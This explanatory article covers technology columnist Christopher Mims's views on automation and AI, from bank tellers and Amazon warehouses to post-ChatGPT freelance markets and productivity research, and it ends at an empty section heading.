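# Christopher Mims on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of jobs

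## Before ChatGPT: Mims on robots, warehouses and jobs

Christopher Mims is a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal who has written about automation and work since the 2010s, first about robots and warehouses and later about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. He joined the Journal in April 2014 from Quartz, a business news site, where he had been lead technology reporter and then technology and science editor, according to the staff memo published in *WSJ names new tech columnist* (Roush, 2014). His book *Arriving Today* (2021) follows a USB charger from Vietnam to a house in Maryland, and much of it is about the people who work beside machines along the way. He published a practical guide, *How to AI*, in January 2026.

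Mims joined the Journal when worry about robots was widespread. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation within a decade or so. Many readers took this to mean that nearly half of all jobs would soon vanish. The economist Bessen (2015) disputed that reading in *Toil and Technology*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, and his argument became the main basis for Mims's own view.

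### Tasks, jobs and sales

The reply starts from the difference between a task and a job. A task is one piece of work, such as counting out cash. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A bank teller, for example, counts cash, answers questions, orders bank cards and prepares money orders. Automation means that a machine or program does a task a person used to do, and the job may remain when a machine takes over one of its tasks.

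Automation affects the number of jobs in two opposing ways. It reduces the labor needed for each unit of output, which reduces employment if output stays the same. It also cuts costs, and if the firm lowers its prices as a result, customers may buy more.

A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a week. A new machine halves the labor in each chair, so 1,000 chairs now need only 50 workers. If cheaper chairs raise sales by 80%, the factory needs 90 workers, 10% fewer than before. If sales rise by 150%, it needs 125, or 25% more. Employment stays the same if sales double. In general, if a machine removes a share *s* of the labor in each unit, sales must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep employment steady.

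Bessen's favorite historical case is the power loom, which automated 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century. Output then had to rise fiftyfold just to keep the same number of weavers employed, yet factory weaving jobs increased because cloth became cheap and people bought vastly more of it. Farming jobs declined with automation because people's demand for food could not grow nearly as much as their demand for cloth.

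### The 2016 column

In a December 2016 column, Mims was optimistic about automation's effect on the economy as a whole. The Dangerous Economist, a teaching blog, excerpted the column in *Automation Can Actually Create More Jobs* (2016), and Low (2016) reposted it in full in *How Automation Could Lead To More Job Creation*. It came days after Amazon introduced a store without cashiers and Donald Trump nominated as labor secretary a fast-food executive who spoke of using ordering kiosks to eliminate workers. Mims called such developments worrying, but argued that productivity gains from automation eventually lead to more wealth, cheaper goods and more spending, and so to more jobs, including in trades that have nothing to do with the machine.

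Mims acknowledged that not everyone gains from automation. Agriculture employed 40% of US workers in 1900 and under 2% by 2016, and manufacturing employment had shrunk in rich countries. New jobs had appeared at both ends of the pay scale while wages in the middle stagnated, which Mims linked to the populism of that year's election. He proposed education and retraining as the remedy, citing the MIT economist David Autor, who pointed out that Denmark spends 25 times as much as the United States, as a share of its economy, on helping displaced workers. As a precedent, Autor pointed to the "high school movement", in which farm states facing mass unemployment late in the 19th century made young people stay in school until 16.

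Mims also argued that AI would not break the pattern, because its techniques applied mostly to narrow areas such as recognizing images and processing speech, whereas humans could do those things and more, and so could move on to new kinds of work. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. The rest of his argument depends less on the state of AI at the time, since it concerns prices and demand and would still hold if AI improved. Mims (2017) repeated in a January column that automation creates more jobs and new kinds of jobs.

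### What happened to the bank tellers

The column opens with bank tellers, an example Mims credits to Bessen. Mims wrote that the number of tellers in America had more than doubled since cash machines arrived in the 1970s. The machines let banks run smaller, cheaper branches, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers in total.

Bessen's own figures, however, imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7% between 1988 and 2004. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose 43%. Branches would have had to increase by 54% to keep the number of tellers constant. In the article, Bessen claimed only that teller jobs did not disappear, partly because tellers took on "relationship banking", which meant getting to know customers and selling them other services.

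Another problem with the doubling is that most of the growth came before most of the cash machines. Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs*, citing another paper by Bessen, gives a count of under 200,000 tellers in 1970 and over 400,000 ten years later. Cash machines were still rare for most of that decade. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts them at 31 per million Americans in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000. Teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, when the machines spread, according to Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, an essay by the investment firm's economist. Bank deregulation also encouraged new branches in those years, so it is hard to say how many opened because of cash machines. The case does support the claim that three decades of automating a teller's most common task did not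 shrink the occupation, which is still striking but weaker than the column's opening line.

Then the occupation did shrink. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Mims was writing six years into the decline, when nearly three in ten of those jobs had gone. Official counts that include part-timers are higher but also fell. Tech Brew gives 449,000 tellers for 2019, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a government career guide, gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035.

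Oks and Schickling both blame mobile banking. Cash machines did some of the teller's tasks, but customers still visited the branch until phones removed the reason to go. Schickling reports that the share of bank customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% by 2025. Demand, whose growth had protected tellers, began to fall. In a comment under Low's repost, a reader named Ken Lonyai had predicted that banks would use mobile banking to close branches, though he wrote that the net effect on banking jobs was not yet known.

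### Robots in local labor markets

Bessen chose bank tellers as his example because their case surprises people, but they are only one occupation. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who would later warn about generative AI as well, and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University studied a whole class of machines, industrial robots. An industrial robot, in the definition they use, is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator.

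Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Because local trouble, such as a labor dispute, might itself push factories to buy robots, comparing zones by their number of robots would mislead. They therefore estimated each zone's exposure to advances in robotics made elsewhere. They measured the growth in robot use in 19 industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States, then weighted each industry by its share of the zone's employment before robots became common. If a fifth of a zone's workers were in an industry that added ten robots per thousand workers, and the zone's other industries added none, its exposure would be roughly two robots per thousand workers.

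In their model, as in the chair factory, automation both reduces and raises the demand for labor. Suppose robots can do a share *θ* of an industry's tasks. When that share rises by a small amount *dθ*, workers lose a fraction *dθ*/(1 − *θ*) of the tasks they still had, so a rise from 50% to 55% takes away a tenth of their remaining work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. A productivity effect works in the opposite direction, as lower costs raise demand for labor in the tasks that robots cannot do. Industries that automate also expand at the expense of others, which brings back some work. The net effect cannot be determined from theory alone, so they looked at what happened to employment and wages between 1990 and 2007.

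Displacement had the larger effect. The table gives the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers and, for comparison, the estimates from the study's first version in 2017.

| Estimate | Share of population in work | Average wages | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 working paper | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.25% to −0.5% | 5.6 (local) |
| 2020, within a commuting zone | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 |
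| 2020, whole country | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

People often quote the 2017 numbers, which NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* summarized that May, but the 2020 figures are the right ones for the country as a whole. These national figures are smaller than the local ones because buyers everywhere benefit from cheaper robot-made goods and owners everywhere share the profits. That adjustment comes from the model rather than directly from the data, so the local estimates are better supported.

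The result survived several checks. The zones most affected by robots after 1990 had followed a similar path to other zones in the previous two decades, and the findings did not depend on the car industry, the heaviest user of robots. Other kinds of computer investment showed no such harm, which suggests that robots differ from much of what people loosely call automation. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the table's national row also gives roughly the modest total effect of the robots added in that period.

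This only partly undercuts the 2016 column, because Mims had conceded that machines replace people in manufacturing and his claim was about the long run. But he expected other jobs to replace the lost ones, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment in the exposed zones also fell in construction, retail and personal services, because people who had lost factory pay spent less nearby. Even after seventeen years, those replacement jobs had not arrived there.

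Later research is less bleak, though it does not overturn the earlier findings. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied 722 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016 and found that robots reduced local employment at first but increased it in later years. They acknowledge that the reversal came mainly from the car industry, which is limited evidence for a general rule. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, followed US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Plants that adopted robots ended up with about 15% more employment than similar plants that did not. But the non-adopters lost jobs, so part of the gain came at competitors' expense, and employment can grow at adopting plants even where the region as a whole loses jobs.

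### Inside the warehouse

By 2021 Mims was focusing less on how many jobs automation leaves and more on what those jobs are like. The Journal ran an excerpt from *Arriving Today* that September, and a licensed reprint is still available from Kanebridge News as *Amazon's Performance Management Needs It's Own Name*. Mims calls Amazon's system for managing workers "Bezosism", after the company's founder, Jeff Bezos. He presents it as the successor to the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who broke factory work into small movements and timed each one with a stopwatch. Amazon instead uses sensors and software that record every item a worker handles.

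The system centers on the "rate", the number of items per hour that a worker must pick from shelves or stow on them. Amazon calculates it from the performance of everyone doing the same task in a building and argues that this keeps it reasonable, but workers told Mims otherwise. Tyler Hamilton, who worked at a Minnesota warehouse, said colleagues who cut corners or lived on energy drinks raised the average, so everyone else had to do the same to keep up. Software issues warnings to workers who fall behind. Austin Morreale, who lasted six weeks in New Jersey, praised his managers and said the pressure came from himself. One day he became lightheaded and sank to his knees, a pause that the system counts as "time off task".

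According to Resilience's *Around the world in a shopping cart* (2021), a review that quotes the book at length, Mims writes that Amazon routinely fires and replaces workers in the bottom quarter. If the slowest keep leaving and some of their replacements are faster, the moving average rises even if nobody cheats, and workers who were safe last month no longer are. The workers Mims interviewed reported that more than half of new hires left within two months. He argues that Amazon can live with this turnover because it has "de-skilled" the work, building the know-how into machines so that a newcomer can learn the job in a day or less, and that the turnover makes it nearly impossible to form a union.

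The book's strongest example of the link between automation and the pace of work is Kiva Systems, the robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva's machines carry shelves to workers, who no longer walk ten miles or more a day. Its founder, Mick Mountz, told Mims that a typical worker went from 100 picks an hour to 300. Each pick then takes a third of the labor, so a warehouse must handle three times as many items to keep its staff. Early customers such as Staples and Walgreens used the robots to store more products and ship them faster, not to shorten the workday on full pay. Amazon says that its warehouses with robots often employ more people than those without. Mims had also argued in his 2016 column that more output absorbs the labor saved, but here he adds the effect on the workers at the picking stations, who keep their jobs and handle three times as many items.

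Mountz told Mims that whether a worker must pick 300 items an hour or 800 depends on the goods and on "management philosophy", so the robots did not dictate the pace. Mims made the same point in *Christopher Mims on Our Interconnected Industrial Ecology*, a podcast episode with the physicist Sean Carroll, contrasting Amazon with unionized car plants, whose workers can object when a faster method is unsafe.

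Injury figures give his account some support. Amazon reported 5.6 injuries per 100 workers in 2019, against 4.8 for US warehouses generally, and told Mims that the difference reflects its more thorough record-keeping. That would not explain a gap within the company. According to Tech Brew, the investigative newsroom Reveal found about nine injuries per 100 workers at Amazon warehouses with robots and about six at those without. Amazon's and Reveal's figures must cover different sites or injuries, since 5.6 cannot be an average of nine and six. Reveal's comparison also does not separate the effect of robots from other differences between warehouses. But the same reporting found that targets rose from 100 items an hour to as many as 400 where robots arrived, which is the mechanism Mims describes.

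Still, Mims did not expect the jobs to disappear. In *Logistical feats* (2022), an interview with the management magazine strategy+business, he said that robots take over tasks, not jobs, and that he had left Amazon's warehouses impressed by how much the machines still could not do. He divided workers into those who use software to manage others, such as a harbor pilot, and those managed by software, such as a subcontracted delivery driver. AI was excellent at recognizing patterns, he said, but it failed at anything that called for agency, such as driving a truck unaided. In the conversation with Carroll, he advised workers to get an education, solve problems and be creative, "because these are the things that the automation can't do for us." A year later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

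## 2024: Mims tests AI on his own job and reports on freelancers

In early 2024 Mims spent two weeks using generative AI for everything he did, at work and at home. In his column about it, "I Tried Using AI to Replace Myself", he wrote that nothing had been so eye-opening since his first smartphone. The column probably appeared around mid-March, judging by the news readers discuss in the comments on *Are We Entering the AI “Cognitive Revolution”?*, a post on the economics blog MishTalk that quotes it at length.

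Mims used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Nomi, along with Otter, which transcribes and summarizes meetings, and the autocomplete feature in Google Docs, which sped up his note-taking. The best chatbots, which cost money, gave good advice on common tasks that people had written about online. They suggested recipes and ingredient substitutions and drew up a marketing plan for a friend's small business. He also used AI to create a logo for an imaginary clothing brand in about five minutes. He wrote the column himself, but said that AI had shaped his thinking and that the piece would probably have been quite different without it.

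He also talked to experts and concluded that a "Cognitive Revolution" was beginning, in which machines would automate knowledge work as they had once automated physical labor. He counted 100 million knowledge workers in the United States and 900 million elsewhere, meaning people paid mainly to handle information, such as analysts and journalists. He thought productivity and total wealth could rise, as they had in the Industrial Revolution.

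### Who eliminates the jobs

Mims kept his old distinction between tasks and jobs. He wrote that AI almost always automated single tasks, and that someone still had to coordinate the tools and do the abstract thinking, which "for now" only humans could do. But he said some jobs, such as customer service, content marketing and writing product listings, consist mostly of tasks that AI can do. He concluded that "while AI isn't going to eliminate jobs, people using AI will."

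Suppose four people write product listings and AI halves the time each listing takes. Two people can now do all the work, so the company can cut two jobs even though AI doesn't do anyone's whole job. As in the chair factory, the company keeps all four only if it wants twice as many listings.

Acemoglu, the economist who had studied industrial robots, told Mims he worried about how companies would make that choice. Mims paraphrased him as saying that firms often use automation mainly to cut head counts rather than to make existing employees more productive, partly because machines are easier to manage than people. Acemoglu expected more inequality between the owners of capital and workers, and among workers. His view is less hopeful than Mims's 2016 column, in which the savings from automation eventually created jobs elsewhere.

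The warning was one reason Mims built his own AI assistant. When he first asked it to suggest a topic for that week's column, it suggested one already on his list, which frightened him. This was weak evidence that AI could replace him, because many technology writers had similar lists in 2024, and a columnist also has to find sources, get them to talk and decide what is true. His two-week test showed that AI was useful for many of his tasks, but not whether the Journal would need fewer columnists.

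### The freelancers' column

Three months later Mims wrote about people who had already lost work. CryptoGlobe, a cryptocurrency news site, summarized his column of June 21, 2024, "AI Doesn't Kill Jobs? Tell That to Freelancers". The column's main example is Jennifer Kelly, a copywriter in Walpole, New Hampshire, who had written about wealth management for three decades. Her clients stopped calling after ChatGPT came out, and her income dropped sharply. Reid Southen, a concept artist for film and television, earned less than half his usual income in 2023. Mims reported that studios were using image generators in the early stages of production, though Hollywood's writers and actors were also on strike for much of that year.

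Mims cited studies of freelance job boards which found that postings for work generative AI does well had fallen by up to 21%. He also spoke to Kelly Monahan, who ran the research institute at Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work. She said that jobs requiring basic writing, coding or translation were disappearing from the site. Upwork makes money when clients hire people, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Lisa B (2024) posted Monahan's remark on Upwork's forum in *AI doesn't kill jobs?*, and another freelancer replied that the key word was "basic" and that experts need not worry yet.

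Upwork's figures on pay partly supported that reply. Since ChatGPT's release, pay for simple, repetitive writing tasks had fallen by more than 15%, while pay for complex data science work had risen by nearly 10%. Pay for complex writing had barely risen. One copywriter, David Erik Nelson of Ann Arbor, Michigan, was getting more work, from clients unhappy with what AI had produced for their technical marketing.

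An Upwork spokeswoman added that average earnings were up 40% for freelancers in fields such as data science who could use AI without being replaced by it. The Oxford researcher Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, also gives 40%, but as the gap between freelancers with AI-related skills and comparable freelancers without them. If the two figures have the same origin, freelancers' earnings may not have risen by 40%.

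### Comparing fields before and after ChatGPT

Kelly's clients might have left for other reasons. Interest rates were rising in those months, for instance, and a company short of money buys fewer articles. Economists try to remove such influences with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in the amount of work in a field that ChatGPT could affect, then subtract the change over the same period in fields it affected less. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, so researchers check whether their trends matched before its release.

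The 21% in Mims's column matches a finding in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a 2024 working paper by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu. They collected 1.39 million job posts from a large, unnamed freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared "automation-prone" work (writing, software and engineering) with "manual-intensive" work (data entry, audio and video). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Writing fell most, by 30%, followed by software and web development at 21% and engineering at 10%.

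These percentages are gaps between two groups, and posts fell in both. Judging from the averages that Demirci and colleagues report, posts in a typical country and week fell by roughly 30% in the automation-prone fields and 12% in the others. That left the automation-prone fields at 70% of their old level and the others at 88%, a gap of about a fifth. The total drop in the automation-prone fields was therefore larger than 21%, but part of it had causes that affected both groups. The 21% estimate may also be too low, since AI can do data entry too and may have reduced demand in the comparison group.

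Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed workers instead of job posts. They used the Upwork work histories of 79,322 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare those who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors' new jobs per month fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers made the same comparison for designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, and found falls of 2.1% in new jobs and 5.2% in earnings. Similar results for different workers at a different time make a coincidence less likely.

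The 2% probably understates the loss of jobs. Hui and colleagues also found that a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of the usual rate. The two results are consistent because the researchers measured jobs on a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. When most months are zeros, as they are for freelancers who start a job every two or three months, a change of 0.02 on that scale can mean a much larger proportional fall.

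### Why posts and earnings differ

Even so, a 21% fall in posts and a 5.2% fall in earnings are compatible. A post leads to income only if the client hires someone, and on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire. A worker's earnings also depend on the price, the hours and how many other people are competing for the job.

Suppose a site has 500 writers and 1,000 writing posts a month, a quarter of which lead to a hire. The writers share 250 jobs a month, or one each every two months. If posts fall by 21%, about 198 jobs remain. If all 500 writers stay, each gets 21% less work on average. If 100 of them give up, the other 400 get only about 1% less than before, and a study of the people still on the site would find almost no harm.

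Some of this seems to have happened. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, summarizes earlier research on Upwork that found fewer new freelancers entering text and coding work after ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues could collect only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had closed an account. They also could not see work outside Upwork, and someone like Kelly may have most of her clients elsewhere. Job posts are therefore the better measure of client demand, while earnings are closer to a measure of the remaining workers' income.

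Freelancers who remain may also be doing different work. In the journal version of the 21% study, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) report that competition among freelancers increased and that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid. Average pay per job can therefore rise because low-paid jobs disappear, even if no one gets a raise.

### Freelance markets in 2025 and 2026

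These early studies cover only the first months of ChatGPT, when the tools were much weaker than today's. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork workers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each field an AI exposure score based on the share of its tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the highest in their sample. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields fell by about 7% relative to a field with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the market had not stabilized after the initial shock.

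Exposure scores are rough guides. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that researchers don't agree on what a high score means. It might mean that an occupation will disappear or only that it will change. But Siddiq and Zhang used the scores to sort fields and then counted contracts, which is a better use of the scores than treating them as forecasts.

They mainly wanted to know what clients now pay for, so they tested how well four kinds of information predicted the number of contracts a worker won: the worker's self-description, education and employment history, ratings and reviews, and hourly price. In exposed fields, the first three became weaker predictors and price became a stronger one. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that part of this result follows automatically from the fall in contracts, so a second test matters more. Workers with strong profiles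 had always won more contracts than those with weak ones, and this advantage shrank by an extra 6% in the most exposed fields, and by 10% in the final year. Demand also moved clearly toward cheaper workers that year. The researchers had most profile details and prices only as of March 2026, so the exact sizes of these changes are less certain.

This casts doubt on the forum member's belief that experts were safe. Hui and colleagues had already found that good reviews and high past earnings did not protect writers, and that the best writers might even have lost more. Their later summary for the think tank Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, states the second point firmly, although many of the estimates behind it were not statistically significant. They favor the explanation that AI lets a weaker freelancer produce work close in quality to a top freelancer's, so clients see less reason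 to pay extra.

Skill still helps freelancers in other fields. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell for writing and translation, especially for short jobs, but rose for skilled freelancers in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming. Novices in those complementary fields lost work. Experts thus seem to benefit when using AI requires their skills, but to lose out when AI can imitate what they produce.

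The newest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in reassuring results. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Their remaining share of posts fell by nearly a third in the year to mid-2026.

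Chin and colleagues argue that there is no simple pattern of substitution. Yet 43 of the 63 fields they studied were either relatively common on ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or less common and gained share, which is a fairly strong pattern. A field could also gain share while its posts declined, because the whole marketplace was shrinking between 2023 and 2025. They also found that fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets 52% higher than other projects in the same field and month. Hourly rates for AI-related work were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours, so clients were mostly buying bigger projects rather than paying higher rates.

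Freelancers also use AI to keep up. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers and describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers work with the help of tools that their clients can use instead of hiring them. Mims's line about people using AI applies here too, but the person who uses AI to take a freelancer's job may be the client.

### From freelance tasks to salaried jobs

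Stephany calls online freelancing an early warning system for offices. He argues that clients buy tasks on an open market, without the long contracts, promotion ladders and unions that slow change elsewhere. Junior staff in law firms and consultancies spend much of their time summarizing documents and drafting reports, tasks similar to the freelance work that has declined.

A client can stop buying a freelancer's articles without firing anyone, giving notice or paying severance. If the freelancer sells only one task, automating it nearly amounts to eliminating the job. An employee's job usually combines several tasks, so it is harder to cut. If AI saves five employees a fifth of their time each, the firm has saved one person's worth of work, but it can cut a position only by reorganizing what all five do. It may prefer to give them more to do, or wait until someone leaves. Brookings gives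 this bundling of tasks as one reason early effects of AI might not appear in ordinary employment statistics, and Hui and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to traditional jobs.

Freelance losses may overstate the total loss of work, because some of it moves to the client's own staff. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, among work-related ChatGPT messages linked to a particular occupation, 43.5% concern tasks from outside the user's own occupation. For example, a marketing manager who drafts the company's blog posts with ChatGPT takes on work that a freelance copywriter used to do.

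Stephany expects workers who sell a bundle of expertise to do better than those who sell one narrow skill. His example is legal translators, who understand terminology and the risks of a mistake. Yet legal translation is among the fields most exposed to AI in Siddiq and Zhang's data. The additional expertise protects workers only while clients believe AI cannot supply it or do not trust AI to do so.

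AI's effect on salaried work is less clear. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) compares the freelance declines with several studies that found little effect on overall employment. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among early-career workers in Denmark, but some research on American payroll records suggests weaker demand for workers exposed to AI.

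## 2025 and 2026: How to AI and the evidence on productivity

*How to AI* (Mims, 2026), published on January 27, offers 24 "laws" for using AI at work. Three of them bear on whether people will keep their jobs: AI is an assistant, not a replacement; it can't create finished products but is great at prototypes; and users should never trust its work without verifying it. If AI's output is never finished and may be wrong, there is still a job for a person to finish and check it. The book's examples include a freelance lawyer who uses AI to prepare for depositions and a small contractor whose software automates construction bids that used to take hundreds of hours.

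This is more hopeful than his 2024 columns, in which he announced a "Cognitive Revolution" and described copywriters losing their clients. In a sponsored SmartBrief interview, *"How To AI" author Christopher Mims makes AI approachable for business leaders*, he said that AI could greatly benefit the people who feel most threatened by it.

Mims has said that AI most benefits professionals who know their field well enough to ask good questions and notice wrong answers, according to *PARC Forum*, the research institute SRI's summary of a talk he gave. "AI rewards people who are good at teaching themselves," he said in the talk. In a podcast conversation summarized in Brady's *How to Ai with Christopher Mims*, he acknowledged that AI may disrupt entry-level hiring but stressed that it mostly makes existing employees more productive. His example was sales teams that use AI analysis to close more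 deals without adding staff. He expected companies that don't adopt AI to lose out to those that do.

In the sales example, AI helps the current team more than it helps people who want to join it. Suppose ten salespeople close 100 deals a month and AI raises that to 130. Without AI, the company would have needed 13 people, so nobody loses a job but three openings never appear. If the extra deals are taken from rivals, the rivals may also cut staff, as in Adrianto and colleagues' study of robots. AI can therefore assist everyone who uses it while the industry as a whole employs fewer people.

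In *What's the best way to adapt to AI?* (March 2026), IT Brew asked Mims about "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes it. Some enthusiasts expected employees to build their own replacements for the software their companies rent. Mims replied that people always want to say this time is different, but "it's never fundamentally different, not on the time scale of a few ..." He accepted that some displacement would occur, but said a company also has to settle who owns the data, who keeps it secure and who can supply the program to the whole workforce. He expected developers to build custom tools that were previously impossible, which would push software vendors to improve. His reasons don't depend on AI writing bad code, so they would still hold for a while if models improved. But they concern software subscriptions, and we can infer little from them about how many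 people companies will employ.

### Who gets faster

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas reviews dozens of studies available by March 2026. Most of the studies that measured people's work found that AI made people more productive. Many also found that the least experienced gained the most, which seems to contradict Mims.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 14–15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced agents resolved 30–35% more. The most skilled agents gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse service. In an experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults, an AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people on a business problem. The gap mostly returned when the researchers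 took the assistant away.

Other studies in the review support Mims. When 758 consultants used GPT-4 on tasks it could handle, they worked 25% faster and produced better results. On a task beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that were confidently worded. Among 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been doing badly did 8–10% worse.

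These results are compatible if the value of expertise depends on how often AI is right. Novices gain most when its answers are reliable, because it supplies knowledge they lack. When its answers may be wrong, users need to know enough to notice. Mims also met people who had chosen to use AI, whereas experimenters give it to people whether or not they would have chosen it. Outside experiments, Imas notes, better-paid and more educated workers use AI most. So Mims may be right about who benefits in practice, even if a novice given the same tool would often gain more.

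Knowing a field well doesn't guarantee that AI will save time, however. The research group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The AI tools of early 2025 made them 19% slower, but afterward they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The sample is small and the tools are out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

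His remark about people who teach themselves has more direct support. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But engineers who asked AI to explain concepts or code scored 65% or more, while those who handed it the whole task tended to score below 40%.

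### Checking the work, and doing more of it

The law about verification limits how much time AI can save. A report that takes an hour to write by hand might take ten minutes with AI. If checking it takes half an hour, the writer saves 20 minutes, and if it takes 50 minutes, the writer saves nothing. The checker also needs the expertise AI was supposed to supply, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026). Its example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with citations that AI had made up.

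Checking takes less work in some jobs. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, included in Imas's review, hospitals used either AI-supported breast screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, from about two per woman to a little over one, and radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 in the standard group. AI assisted the radiologists, which is consistent with Mims's law, but it also replaced nearly half the readings. Whether a hospital needs fewer radiologists as a result depends on how many more scans it wants, much as in the chair factory example.

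Workers may also fill the time they save with more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley's business school studied about 200 employees at an American technology company from April to December 2025. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes their initial findings from Harvard Business Review. Employees ran several AI agents at once, wrote code by hand while AI wrote another version, and revived projects they had long put off. They felt they had a partner and were making progress, but they constantly switched attention, checked output and started more tasks than they finished. Willison, a programmer, recognized the effect and wrote that an hour or two of such work could use up the day's mental energy.

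Mims had described something similar in Amazon's warehouses, but Amazon set the pace there, while the technology employees in the Berkeley study added much of the work themselves. His own experience with AI has been happier. He told Brady that AI transcription lets him conduct interviews on walks, without typing notes. But a columnist has one column to finish and considerable freedom over how to do it. The Berkeley findings come from one company and may not apply to others, but they show how AI could raise output without making work any lighter.

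Managers may not notice this, because they report saving much more time than their staff do. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by Section, an AI consulting firm. Two-thirds of ordinary employees said AI saved them at most two hours a week, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight. The executives' answers are hard to reconcile with a survey in Imas's review in which top executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

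### From faster tasks to more productive firms

When AI speeds up one task, the time spent on the rest of the job limits how much a worker's output can rise. If a programmer spends 40% of the day writing code and AI doubles the speed, the same work takes 80% of the day, and output can rise by at most 25%. In general, when a task takes up a share *s* of working time and becomes *k* times faster, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Even instant coding would raise this programmer's output by only 67%, because meetings and code reviews would take as long as before.

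The firm-level studies in Imas's review find modest gains. Aldasoro and colleagues used data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity, or output per hour worked, by 4% on average. They found no short-run job losses, and pay rose. Firms that also spent more on training gained more. But Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than 80% of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment over three years, although about 70% used AI.

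For the sales teams, the best evidence comes from seven experiments in online retail, in which customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%. An older study gives some support to the claim that adopters will outcompete other firms. It found that firms that invested more in AI in the years before 2018 grew faster. Over eight years, a typical difference in investment was associated with an extra 20% growth in sales and an extra 18% in staff. These firms grew by developing new products, and their sales per worker did not rise. They used earlier kinds of AI, so newer adopters may not get the same results. Still, the study shows that a company can outcompete its rivals with AI while hiring more people.

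### The national figures

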